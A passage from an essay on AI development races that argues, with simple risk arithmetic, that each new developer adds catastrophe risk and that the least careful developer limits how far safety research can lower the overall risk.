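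The motive is hard to infer from the proposal, because a company worried about either racing or competition could favour a rule that reduces the number of developers. Exempting small custom models would address much of Sacks's complaint, but it would not help a start-up trying to reach the frontier, and it would leave a gap if small models are dangerous too. Safety advocates have long warned about models that people can download and strip of their safeguards.

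A law also binds only the developers within its jurisdiction. If the group consists of states, a country whose laboratories all comply is in the same position as a single laboratory that holds back. Amodei answers, in Mowshowitz's summary, that the United States has other ways to slow China down and enough of an advantage to take reasonable precautions. This argument depends on the size of the lead, which a long slowdown would use up.

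### The least careful developer

In the race model, only the winner's precautions matter, but a less advanced system could also cause a catastrophe. If any of several developers could cause one, each newcomer adds its own risk, and total risk rises unless the newcomer's published research reduces the risk from other developers by at least as much.

If ten developers each have an independent 1% chance of causing a catastrophe, adding an eleventh raises the overall risk from 9.6% to 10.5%. To prevent that increase, the newcomer's findings would have to cut every developer's risk by about an eleventh. That might be possible if the newcomer added a tenth to the industry's safety research and the others did not cut back. In the first table of computing power, however, the others do cut back, and an eleventh developer raises total research by less than 0.1%.

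Newcomers may also be less careful than existing developers. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that the least cautious actor may determine the outcome. It cites a 2020 count of 72 research programmes on artificial general intelligence in 37 countries, several run by people who dismissed safety concerns. Few of those programmes were likely to reach the frontier, so the count greatly overstates the number that mattered. More could reach it if powerful systems become cheaper to build.

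A careless developer can undo less of the careful developers' work if well-built AI systems can defend against dangerous ones. Amodei expects well-built systems to be among the best tools against AI that others build carelessly or misuse. If he is right, the best safety work can protect people even from the least careful developer's AI, as one good vaccine can protect people from a disease. If attack is easier than defence, safety depends more on the least careful developer, as an island's protection from the sea depends on the lowest stretch of its dyke.

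The least careful developer then limits how much research can reduce the overall risk. Suppose ten developers use published methods to lower their risk from 1% to 0.1% each, while an eleventh ignores the methods and has a risk of 5%. The overall risk falls from 14% to 5.9%. Further research that only the ten adopt cannot bring it below 5%, but persuading the eleventh to use existing methods would bring it down to 1.1%.
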